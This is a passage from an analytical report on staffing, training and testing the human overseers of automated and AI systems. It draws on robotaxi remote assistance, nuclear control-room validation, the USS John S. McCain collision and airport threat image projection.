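| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from the Philippines |
| Zoox | United States | US | At worst 333 milliseconds |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and Markey's office objected that getting a Philippine licence does not require knowledge of American roads. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in local road rules and that only staff in the United States handle the most complex cases, such as collisions.

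All seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents intervene. Waymo also declined to disclose its ratio of agents to vehicles, calling it confidential, although its published totals give the average. The frequency of requests matters more, because without it and the handling time, nobody outside the companies can calculate the offered load or judge whether 70 agents are too few.

The report gives more attention to transmission delay, which matters a great deal for driving a car remotely. For an agent who gives advice, 100 milliseconds matters little compared with the minutes a car may spend in a queue. Waymo did give the average time from request to answer, "a matter of seconds", but that average would hide a surge like the one in San Francisco.

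The companies replied that their agents advise and do not drive. The car remains in control, requests information when it is uncertain, and can reject the answer. Under Aurora's safety requirements, a truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if an agent never responds. Tesla is a partial exception, because its staff may drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February had used it only in training.

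This reply is convincing on collisions, since no agent could respond fast enough to prevent one and the cars do not depend on agents to do so. It is weaker on what happens while a car waits for help. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't qualify for level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which requires a car to be able to reach a safe state without help. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggests that a car might even count as level 2, which requires human supervision, for the few tens of seconds in which it seeks help. Whatever the correct label, a car stopped in front of a fire engine needs an answer at once, even though one in a parking space can wait for an hour, so the company needs more agents the more often its cars stop where they are in the way.

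In a case investigated by the NTSB, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. This also casts doubt on the assurance that cars will reject bad advice. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist, but if it asks a question because it cannot interpret the scene, it may be unable to recognise a wrong answer. Agents therefore need time to look properly, and pressure to clear a queue reduces that time.

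An agent who only answers requests also cannot catch a mistake that the car does not detect. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests. A company that wanted people to find undetected mistakes would have to staff that work separately, because the workload depends on how many hours of driving they watch rather than on how often they receive requests.

### Planning for a surge

Few organisations could afford to keep enough people on duty for the worst hour of the year. They can instead limit the number of machines in operation to what the staff could handle in a surge:

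machines = people on duty / (surge requests per machine per hour × handling time in hours)

If each car makes 12 requests an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle at most 700 cars. The company in the earlier example would have to take at least 100 of its 800 cars off the road, and more to keep the queue short. It would have to do this early enough that the cars can still reach somewhere to park.

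Zoox does something like this. It monitors how busy its agents are, and it can bring in more agents, transfer work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Zoox doesn't specify in its letter when these measures start, although the timing largely determines whether they work. As with any other stop, the organisation should write down the trigger in advance, such as 80% utilisation.

A bill in Washington, DC would let a city department set ratios of remote operators to vehicles and limit the operators' hours (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). A ratio is easy to check, but one agent for every 43 vehicles may be enough on an ordinary Saturday and far too few in a power cut. A limit on waiting time in a simulated emergency would test the company's software and queue as well as its number of staff.

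### Crews too small to notice

Queueing formulas account for tasks that arrive as alerts or requests, but not for the attention people need to notice problems nobody has reported yet. A small crew stops looking for those problems before it drops other work.

Arigi and Eitrheim (2024), in *Staffing in Small Modular Reactors*, studied 20 licensed nuclear operators in eight crews, four with two people and four with three. Each crew ran six simulated reactors from one control room and organised itself as it liked. In the two-person crews, each operator typically took three reactors. As the scenarios grew harder, operators in these crews stopped checking each other's actions and relied more on alarms. The three-person crews often kept one person free to watch all six reactors.

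In one scenario, a reactor's power rose abnormally. All the three-person crews noticed it on the large overview screen within seconds, but the two-person crews missed it for at least a few minutes. Yet operators in both groups reported similar workloads. The smaller crews had apparently kept their work manageable by dropping the checks, so a manager who only asked how busy they felt would have missed the difference.

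The study included only eight crews, so its results are preliminary. The first two crews, apparently both two-person crews, also received classroom training instead of simulator practice, which may have contributed to the slower detection.

Earlier experiments do not show that larger crews always perform better. Arigi and Eitrheim describe a study published in 2000 in which four-person crews outperformed three-person crews in a conventional plant, but two-person crews outperformed four-person crews in an advanced one. The researchers attributed this to control room designs that suited different crews. A crew size that works with one interface may therefore fail with another. This is a good reason for 10 CFR 53.730 to require human factors analyses to support a staffing plan, and for NuScale to have tested its three-person crew in a simulator.

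### The Littoral Combat Ship

The US Navy designed the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship, around a core crew of 40, plus specialists for its aircraft and mission equipment. Automation would replace some sailors, and contractors ashore would do much of the maintenance. The Navy expected the smaller crew to lower costs over the life of the ship.

In 2013 the first ship, USS Freedom, began a ten-month deployment to Singapore, after the Navy had added ten people to its core crew. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2014 that sailors still slept only about six hours a day on average, against a Navy standard of eight. If the missing sleep went into work, 50 sailors were working an extra 100 hours a day between them, about as much as eight more sailors would work on 12-hour days. The ship kept running partly because its crew slept too little,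 which a staffing table would not show.

Relying on contractors restricted where the ship could operate, because they had to be able to reach it. In 2016 the Navy reorganised the programme and combined the core and mission crews into one of about 70. The ships had little room for more people, and Freedom had needed extra bunks before it deployed. The deployment is a single case on a new ship with mechanical problems, so some of the extra work would have disappeared with experience. But the Navy had fixed the crew size in the design before testing whether so few people could do the work at sea.

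### Experts who are not on site

An organisation can manage with fewer posts by keeping its experts on call, if they can arrive and solve the problem in the time available.

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the British air traffic control company NATS lost the system that automatically processes flight plans. An airline had submitted a valid plan whose route included two places with the same code, one in North Dakota and one in France. The software could not resolve the ambiguity and shut down, as its designers intended when it could not guarantee safe data. The backup received the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

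Controllers had about four hours of stored flight data, so NATS had that long to find and fix the fault. After that, staff would have to enter flight plans by hand at a small fraction of the normal rate. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, the British aviation regulator, found that the more senior engineer on call was at home. Remote attempts to restart the system failed, and the engineer then took about an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not ask the software's manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure, when the stored data had already run out.

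The manufacturer identified the cause soon afterwards, and NATS restored the system nearly five hours after it failed. NATS kept aircraft safe by restricting the number of flights, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

The time test from the section on dividing the work applies to experts as well as operators:

time to call + time to travel + time to diagnose + time to repair < time available

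In this case, an expert on site would have saved an hour and a half, though they might also have failed to fix the unfamiliar fault. Calling the manufacturer in the first hour would probably have saved more time without adding to salaries. An organisation that depends on outside experts should therefore set a time by which staff must call them, even if they still hope to solve the problem themselves. It should also test the arrangement on a holiday or at night, when the fewest people are on site.

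## Choosing and training overseers and keeping their skills

Organisations calculate staffing levels on the assumption that everyone on duty can do the job. Whether overseers can do it depends on whom the organisation chooses, what it teaches them and how much they still remember when the system fails. The EU AI Act requires deployers to assign competent overseers, but it is hard to judge the competence of people who rarely have to intervene.

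### Whom to choose

An overseer has to know the work well enough to recognise a wrong output, and moderate experience may not be enough. In the mammogram experiment described in the first section, wrong suggestions misled moderately experienced readers almost as badly as beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the moderately experienced readers' accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and only the very experienced did much better. A hospital that cannot put a very experienced radiologist on every shift should plan for a second opinion on doubtful cases.

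After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every American nuclear plant to have a shift technical advisor on duty from January 1980. The advisor needed an engineering degree or equivalent and training in how the plant behaves in an accident, and gave the shift supervisor an independent assessment of what was going wrong. The NRC meant the separate post to be temporary, until operators' own training improved, and in 1985 it let plants combine the job with that of a senior operator.

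In 2021 NRC staff accepted NuScale's plan (2021) for a crew of three licensed operators with no advisor. NuScale had tested crews of that size in a simulator, in scenarios chosen to overload them. Such tests are a reasonable way to decide whether training can replace a specialist, although the crew loses a colleague whose only job in an emergency is to think about the diagnosis.

### Deriving the training from the job

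American nuclear plants must base their training on a five-step method called the systems approach to training. The last column of this table applies the steps to nurses who oversee the insulin system from earlier sections.

| Step | What the trainers do | Example for the insulin system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyse the job | List the tasks people will have to perform | Check the age of a glucose reading, question a dose that assumes the patient is still being fed, stop the pump, set doses by hand |
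| 2. Set objectives | State what a trainee must be able to do afterwards | On reaching the bed, find a doubled dose, stop the pump and give sugar within 9 minutes |
| 3. Design the training | Choose lessons and exercises that meet the objectives | A short lesson on how the system forecasts glucose, then practice on a real pump with a simulated patient |
| 4. Test mastery | Check each trainee against the objectives | Each nurse deals with several faults alone, without knowing which is coming |
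| 5. Revise | Correct the course in light of how people perform at work | If nurses have approved doses after feeding stopped, add that case |

The 9 minutes is the time left for the bedside nurse in the time test described in the section on dividing the work. An objective such as "understand the system's limitations" would be much less useful, because nobody can tell whether a nurse has met it.

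A new nuclear plant must have its training programmes in place 18 months before it first loads fuel. Starting early gives designers time to change the equipment if trainees can't learn a task reliably.

### Three kinds of knowledge

The job analysis for an overseer usually turns up three kinds of knowledge, and people acquire each in a different way.

**Knowledge of the task** lets a nurse choose an insulin dose without the system and recognize when a dose is wrong for the patient. It comes mostly from professional education and practice.

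Overseers have to learn **how their particular AI fails** from the provider's test results, the deployer's own trials and incident records. A general course on AI, like the one the physicians in Pakistan had taken, does not teach this. An update can change the system's errors, as one did with the Würzburg bleeding detector, so overseers need to hear about the change before they use the new version.

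**Knowledge of how to intervene** means knowing how to use the controls to reject an output, stop the system, take over and confirm who is in control. People can learn this only on the actual controls or a faithful copy. An operator who is excellent at the task can still fail to intervene correctly, as happened on an American warship in 2017.

### The USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, although the destroyer's steering was working throughout. The collision killed ten sailors, injured 48 and did more than $100 million of damage to the destroyer, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

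A year earlier, the Navy had replaced the ship's traditional controls with touch screens. The sailor at the helm could control both steering and speed, or hand either to the next station, the lee helm. In normal mode, both sailors had to confirm a transfer of steering. In backup manual mode, another station could take the steering without the helmsman's agreement, so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

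Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, found that the captain had stopped trusting the system after months of false alarms. He often chose backup mode because it gave him more direct control, but did not realise that it removed a safeguard.

The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* and the ProPublica investigation give this sequence:

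| Time | What happened | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| 04:36 | The captain orders backup manual mode | The ship is now easier to control |
| 05:19 | He sees the helmsman struggling with steering and speed together, and orders speed control moved to the lee helm | The helmsman will keep the steering |
| 05:20:39 | The steering moves to the lee helm too, and the rudder returns to the centre | Nobody notices |
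| 05:21 | The ship drifts left, and the helmsman reports a loss of steering | The steering has failed |
| 05:22:05 | The captain orders the ship to slow down, but only the left propeller slows, which turns the ship left faster | Both propellers are slowing |
| 05:23:01 | Sailors at the stern take over the steering | They now have control |
| 05:23:16 | Control jumps back to the helm after a sailor on the bridge presses a red button | The button sends control to the stern |
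| 05:23:27 | The stern regains control | |
| 05:23:58 | The ships collide | |

The red button was an override that gave control to whichever station pressed it, the opposite of what many of the crew thought. In findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the NTSB judged that if the crew had pressed the button on the bridge as soon as the steering seemed to fail, they would have regained control and probably avoided the collision.

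Their training explains why. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching the system had received 30 to 60 minutes of instruction on it. He had cleared sailors on loan from another ship, which had different controls, without training them properly. The helmsman had steered the destroyer alone only six times and remembered splitting the controls once or twice. The Navy found that even the most senior officer responsible for the training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles.

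A better manual might have helped. ProPublica found that the Navy's manual did not fully explain how to split steering and speed in backup mode and left out the on-screen button that makes the two propellers respond together. The interface made this worse because the only sign of which station had the steering was a small box of green text, slightly larger than ordinary print.

Investigators never established who moved the steering. Three sailors denied doing it, and the NTSB concluded that someone had probably taken it from the lee helm by mistake. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touch screens' design had made the errors more likely and that the watch team was acutely fatigued.

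The Navy prosecuted the captain and the chief petty officer, who both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. A Navy spokesman maintained that the navigation system had not played a major role, which is hard to reconcile with the Navy's plan to install physical throttles and simpler screens on its destroyers. ProPublica, by contrast, wondered whether any amount of training could have been adequate for such a design. Training could at least have taught the crew what the red button did. But sailors should not need training to know which station is steering the ship, and a large, permanent display of the station in control would have shown this to everyone on the bridge.

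The NTSB recommended that helmsmen show they are proficient in every function of the system, including transferring steering and speed control between all stations. Within the five steps, this adds a task to the job analysis and a test of that task. The Navy now requires captains to certify that their crews can make these transfers. Overseers of AI systems also need to practice transfers wherever control can pass between a person and the machine, or between a local and a remote operator.

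### Training against automation bias

Most courses warn people that the AI can be wrong. Experiments suggest that it works better to let trainees experience the errors.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and other readings. They first learned to find and fix faults by hand, and all were then warned that the aid might fail. For half of them, the aid also failed during training. It raised no alarm for two of ten faults, and an experimenter told them afterwards what they had missed.

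In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. It later missed another and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned and trained with real misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

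The effect on the first miss is very large, though each percentage comes from only about ten people. By the second miss, the students who had only been warned had nearly caught up, because they had experienced a failure themselves. On a hospital ward, a patient might die the first time an overseer experiences a failure, which is a good reason to provide that experience in training.

The last row of the table shows that training on one kind of failure may not prepare people for another. Students who had learned that the aid could stay silent checked the readings more often while it was silent, but they did not check its diagnoses any more carefully. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. Radiologists who use a bleeding detector therefore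 need to practise with missed bleeds as well as false flags, and overseers need similar practice for every other function that can fail.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested wrong diagnoses again in a larger experiment. They gave 88 students the same kind of task and told all of them to check every diagnosis. For half, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 4.5% of the students who had seen it fail followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others. It made no significant difference whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in between. The longer sessions lasted only about two hours, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit lasts through months of correct outputs.

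Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Six had skipped some of the checks, but the other five had opened every reading needed to show that the aid was wrong. When questioned, four of the five seemed to have taken in little or nothing of what they had looked at. A log showing that an overseer opened the right screens is therefore weak evidence of real checking. Trainers should ask overseers what the readings were and what they meant.

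Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review of the wider research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They wrote that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey had worked on both spacecraft experiments, and their results are compatible with the review if "prevented" means eliminated, because exposure to failures made some errors much rarer among students in a laboratory but did not remove them. Designers should use such training but still assume that overseers will accept some wrong outputs.

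### Losing the skill to do the task

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators who only monitor a process lose the ability to control it. The best-known recent evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

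Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics began using it routinely. Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* puts the total at more than 1,400 examinations by experienced doctors. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

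The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed in the same months could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, and that the heavier workload might explain the fall. The objection is serious because hurried doctors find fewer growths with or without AI.

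Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but grown used to a system that pointed out growths, and so searched less actively when it was off. That would be easier to correct than a loss of skill, but patients would be no better off in the meantime. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test both groups without it. Until such a study is done, the Polish result is a good reason for a hospital to monitor unaided performance, but not a reliable estimate of how much skill its doctors will lose.

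In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. The sample is small, but the result is worrying for AI oversight, which consists almost entirely of this kind of mental work.

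People may also fail to notice their own decline, a possibility raised in the title of *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*. On the Polish figures, a doctor who used to find adenomas in about 28 of every 100 patients would now find them in about 22. Chance alone often moves that count by four or five in either direction, so the doctor could attribute the drop to bad luck. To see the change, an organisation has to pool results from many examinations or give its staff a standard set of test cases.

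### Keeping the skill

The obvious remedy for skill loss is to do some of the work without the AI. The FAA has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. In medicine, working without the AI could deprive a patient of its help. A radiologist can avoid this problem by reading a scan unaided and then comparing the result with the AI's output, but this takes longer and, as the veterinary study found, can lead to good advice being rejected. A doctor who performs colonoscopies can practise on recorded examinations instead.

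Simulators are better suited to emergencies, which are too rare or dangerous to practise on the job. Morrow and Hughes Green call regular training, realistic simulation and practice scenarios essential for nuclear operators who seldom act by hand, though they do not say how much skill each preserves. There is also an encouraging anecdote from the McCain, whose crew had practised leaving their sleeping quarters blindfolded. When the collision flooded one compartment, a sailor swam out underwater, feeling his way past the debris, and later said the drill had been essential to his escape.

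How often people need to practise is still largely a matter of judgement. American reactor operators must work at least five 12-hour shifts or seven 8-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. These shifts keep them familiar with the control room, but a quiet shift gives them no practice in handling an accident, so they also take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

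An examination for AI overseers has to include enough wrong outputs. If the AI is right in 95 of 100 test cases, a candidate who accepts everything scores 95%. The examiner should therefore report two scores, one for the wrong outputs the candidate caught and one for the right outputs the candidate accepted. Ten wrong outputs are too few for a reliable result. If the pass mark is 80% of wrong outputs caught, a candidate who catches 70% in the long run still has a 38% chance of passing a test with only ten.

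The examination should also require candidates to work for a period without the AI and to take over from it using the real controls, because someone can be good at spotting errors and still not know how to take over. Anyone who fails should work under supervision until they pass. The organisation needs spare staff to cover for them, or managers will be tempted to pass candidates who should fail.

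## Testing oversight before and during use

An examination tests one person, but an overseer works with a screen, alarms, written procedures and usually colleagues. Each of these can be good enough alone, but the combination can still fail when several things go wrong at once. The most direct test is to watch overseers use the complete system, first in a simulator and then on the job.

### Integrated system validation

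Before a system goes into use, nuclear designers test it in a step called integrated system validation, the last of the three checks in element 10 of NUREG-0711. The NRC defines this step as an evaluation that uses "performance-based tests" to determine whether hardware, software and people together meet their requirements.

The design team first writes the scenarios by listing plant conditions, tasks and complications, such as a failed instrument, and combining them into events that a crew could really face. NUREG-0711 warns against relying on scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or likely to end well. The NRC reviewed the scenarios and test plan for NuScale's twelve-reactor control room before the validation trials, so that NuScale could correct any weakness in the method first.

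The crews should resemble the people who will run the plant, with a similar spread of age, skill and experience. They should not include designers or people chosen for performing well. According to the NRC, NuScale selected 22 people for its 2018 validation. Nine had held licences at commercial reactors, eight had other experience of operating commercial or naval reactors, and five had engineering degrees but had never operated a plant.

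The simulator has to look and respond like the real control room, down to the delays in the data. It also needs the screens and procedures that a scenario does not call for, because otherwise the crew could guess what was coming. NuScale had no finished plant to copy, so its engineers checked the simulator against design calculations and expert knowledge. The simulator room had two structural columns that the real control room would not. The NRC accepted them because they could block an operator's view and so made the test harder. A simulator for AI oversight also has to reproduce the AI's mistakes, so it has to run the actual version of the model on realistic inputs.

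The people who run the test can bias it. NuScale scripted the testers' answers to crews' questions and first tried the test on a separate crew. NUREG-0711 says that observers should never have worked on the design, but NuScale wanted to include some designers because they knew what each feature was meant to do. The NRC agreed after NuScale added three safeguards: two observers would be independent, NuScale would keep their original notes, and senior managers would settle any disagreement over how to treat an observation. The notes are probably a more useful safeguard than the managers, who are hardly neutral judges because their company sells reactors.

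Testers usually measure three things:

| Measure | How testers obtain it | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Simulator records and observers show whether the crew completed each task correctly and in time | The design fails until the designers fix the problem |
| Workload | Participants rate mental demand, time pressure, frustration and other demands on a scale of 0 to 100, the NASA Task Load Index | Interviews to find the cause |
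| Situation awareness | Participants answer questions about the state of the plant at preset points | Interviews to find the cause |

Only the first of these determines whether the design passes. A crew can feel hard pressed and still do everything right. The two-person crews, however, reported a normal workload after they had stopped checking each other's actions.

To pass, crews should also have to finish with time to spare, because real crews vary more than a handful of test crews. For tasks that directly help to prevent core damage or a large release of radioactivity, NuScale required crews to finish within 75% of the time available. In the 2018 validation, no crew used more than 28% of the available time for the two important human actions. A crew that failed at the first attempt could therefore have tried twice more and used 84% of the time in total.

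Fixing a problem found during validation changes the design that the crews tested, so the NRC used an audit to check that such changes had not undermined the validation results. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory recommend validating throughout the design process when utilities modernise existing control rooms, to avoid some of these late changes. NuScale similarly tested its staffing plan two years before the full validation.

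### Three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale wanted to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room. The NRC's rules did not cover more than two reactors per control room. They also required a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, which could have meant twelve people, so NuScale had to show that fewer were enough.

NuScale first tested control room crews of six. In August 2016, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports, two crews each completed three demanding scenarios over two weeks, one of which the NRC audited. The crews met every criterion. In 2018 a new group of operators, only one of whom had taken part in the first test, did well in the full validation. In May 2019 NuScale tested crews of three, in which one person served as both shift manager and control room supervisor and the other two worked as reactor operators.

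NuScale (2021) describes the revised test, for which the company wrote three new scenarios because the old ones had circulated internally and participants might have seen them. A computer picked the first set of events at random from a list of high-workload tasks to make the choice less predictable.

| Scenario | What happened | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A module leaked coolant and its fuel was damaged | The simulator did not let the crew's actions succeed |
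| 2 | One module had an accident with severe consequences | Other events on a second module demanded attention |
| 3 | One event affected all the modules | The crew had to work through a long series of manual shutdown steps |

Two crews each ran all three scenarios, for a total of six trials. Beforehand, the participants had 30 hours of simulator practice and four hours of classroom revision, in addition to 120 hours in the simulator and 260 in the classroom for the 2018 validation. Only three of the 20 events in the test had appeared in practice.

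The crews completed every task except one administrative task in one trial of the third scenario. That task had no time limit, and the crew had put it aside to deal with a fault on one of the modules. NRC staff, whose evaluation NuScale published with the plan, considered this sensible. Situation awareness scores ranged from 90% to 100% and averaged 97%. Average workload scores ranged from 10 to 28 out of 100. The highest single workload score, 80, came from a supervisor in the first scenario, and both supervisors said that being unable to save the reactor had been very stressful.

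### What the approval depends on

In May 2021 NRC staff accepted the three-person crew as a basis for future licence applications, provided that the plant meets certain conditions:

- The safety analysis relies on no operator action in any design-basis event, meaning any of the accidents that the plant's safety systems must be able to handle.
- The plant has only two important human actions. Both are easy to recognise, and one operator can carry out either of them from the control room.
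- The interface keeps the features that helped the crews, such as a display of the critical safety functions with direct links to the right procedures.
- The operators' training covers specified subjects, including how to limit damage to a reactor core.

An applicant also has to reassess the plan if the crew takes on duties that the test left out, such as directing refuelling or serving in the fire brigade.

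The first two conditions matter most because of how little the test could prove by itself. If n crews attempt a task and all succeed, the true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For two crews, the limit is 78%. Even if all six trials had been independent repetitions of one task, which they were not, it would be 39%. The plan for the 2018 validation called for at least two crews per scenario, and NRC staff had also doubted that two would give users enough opportunities to discover problems with the design.

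According to *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997), testing more crews gives more confidence, but a test needs fewer crews if the outcome depends little on what people do. NuScale's design meets that condition. According to the NRC's *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021), automatic actions keep each module safe for at least 72 hours without help from the operators, even with assumed equipment failures. The argument for three operators therefore rests mostly on the reactor's design, with the simulator results as support. A company whose AI system is safe only if somebody notices its errors cannot claim the same confidence from testing two crews.

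Another weakness of the sample was that all the participants came from the 2018 validation. NuScale chose them by availability and location, regardless of how well they had done, but they may still have known the control room better than a newly licensed crew would.

All three operators were also in the control room when each scenario began, although the plan lets one be elsewhere on site. NuScale argued that the remaining two would have plenty of time, and NRC staff agreed because one operator can perform either of the important actions. The argument is reasonable, but a trial that began with one operator absent would have provided better evidence at little extra cost.

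The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's expert advisers, supported the smaller crew in its letter *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), but recommended adding an independent engineer during the first start-up, until operators had experience with several modules. It also warned that operators might become over-confident in the computerised interface, and asked for drills in which the interface fails partially and confusingly as well as completely. Any test of AI oversight should include partial failures, because they can be harder to notice than a blank screen. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had screens full of current data, but their alarm program had silently stopped.

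The trials also concentrated on busy periods. They could not show how well three people watch twelve reactors on a quiet night after months without a fault. No simulator test of reasonable length can show this, so some checking has to continue during operation.

### Checklists and experiments

AI has no routine equivalent of integrated system validation yet. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation meets the oversight requirements of the EU AI Act.

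The cheaper way to test oversight is with a checklist. An auditor confirms that the system has a stop button and that the overseers have been trained and told about automation bias. But an organisation can satisfy every item and still have overseers who catch none of the system's errors. Uber's test car in Tempe had a trained operator, a brake pedal, a rule against phones and a camera facing the driver, yet it struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018.

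The other way is to run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override it in the right cases. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as two kinds of explanation, to see which helps overseers more. Experiments produce direct evidence, but a small company may lack the money and expertise to run them, and the results from one workplace may not apply to another. Some requirements are also hard to score. Researchers can plant a wrong insulin dose, but people disagree about what makes a hiring decision unfair, so there may be no agreed answer to compare the overseer's decision with.

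Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. Their paper discusses both methods without testing them. For high-risk systems, possible harm would be a better reason to run an experiment than an unclear checklist result, because the Tempe example shows that a checklist result can be clear but wrong.

### How many planted errors a test needs

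An experiment needs wrong outputs for the overseer to catch, and a good AI system may not produce enough of them. Testers can plant some. If an overseer misses a share m of errors, the chance of catching n in a row is:

(1 − m)^n

An overseer who misses 5% has a 5.1% chance of catching 58 in a row and a 4.8% chance of catching 59. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, an overseer therefore has to catch 59 planted errors without missing one. Stricter claims need far more:

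| Miss rate to rule out | Errors to catch in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Good overseers will often fail this test. Someone who misses only 1% of errors has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59. If the testers allow one miss, they must include 93 errors in the test to support the same claim, but this overseer's chance of passing rises from 55% to 76%.

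The calculation assumes that the planted errors are independent and resemble real ones. Catching 59 doubled insulin doses shows very little about whether a nurse would notice a dose based on another patient's readings. Testers also cannot certify individuals by pooling results. If ten nurses catch six errors each, the 60 successes support a claim about the group, but one of the nurses could still be poor at catching errors. Testers also have to count how many correct outputs each person rejects, as in an examination.

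Testers also have to decide how often errors appear in the test. If one output in 20 is wrong and each output takes 30 seconds to review, an overseer sees 59 errors in about ten hours. If one in 1,000 is wrong, seeing 59 errors would take 492 hours. Only the shorter test is practical, but it probably overstates the overseer's ability to catch errors, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

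### False threats at airport checkpoints

Airport security has the same problem, because screeners look at X-ray images of thousands of bags and almost never see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag during normal work. If the screener notices something suspicious and presses a button, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial. If the screener lets the bag pass, a message reports the miss. The screener then checks the bag again without the false image, in case it also contains a real threat.

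The main result is the share of false threats that each screener detects. This figure includes the effects of boredom, fatigue and queues, which a classroom test leaves out, because the images appear unannounced during an ordinary shift. Screeners also get immediate feedback on errors that would otherwise probably go unnoticed. Mackworth found that feedback could reduce the decline in his radar watchers' vigilance.

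The figure covers only part of the checkpoint's work. It does not show whether the officer who opens a suspicious bag would find the weapon, or whether screeners would recognise a device missing from the image library. If the library is small or old, screeners may learn to recognise its pictures. An airport can test the later steps by sending undercover staff through with real objects.

Planting threat images also changes the behaviour it measures, because screeners should be more likely to find real threats when threats appear more often. An airport that measures good performance and then stops inserting the images therefore cannot assume that the performance will last.

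### Planting errors in an AI system

An organisation can do the same with AI outputs, but it has to choose where to insert the errors. In the example from the section on alarms, if it feeds 100 harmful outputs into the detector, the detector and the person who reads its flags will together catch about 67, which measures the whole arrangement. If it instead puts 100 among the flagged outputs, the reader, who misses 30%, will catch about 70. This shows how much of the loss is due to the reader. An organisation needs both tests to know whether to improve the detector or help the reader.

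An error planted to test human oversight must never cause harm. If a nurse approves a planted wrong dose of insulin, separate software has to block it before it reaches the pump and notify the nurse of what happened. That block is a safety function, so engineers have to test it before anyone plants an error. If they cannot guarantee that the block will work, the oversight test should use a simulated patient.

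Overseers should know that tests occur but not when. They may then start to dismiss strange outputs as probable tests, so they should be required to respond the same way to every error, real or planted, and be told which it was only after they have acted. Using the results mainly for training helps keep the timing secret, because people who fear punishment have a reason to warn one another when a test is under way.

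### What an override rate can hide

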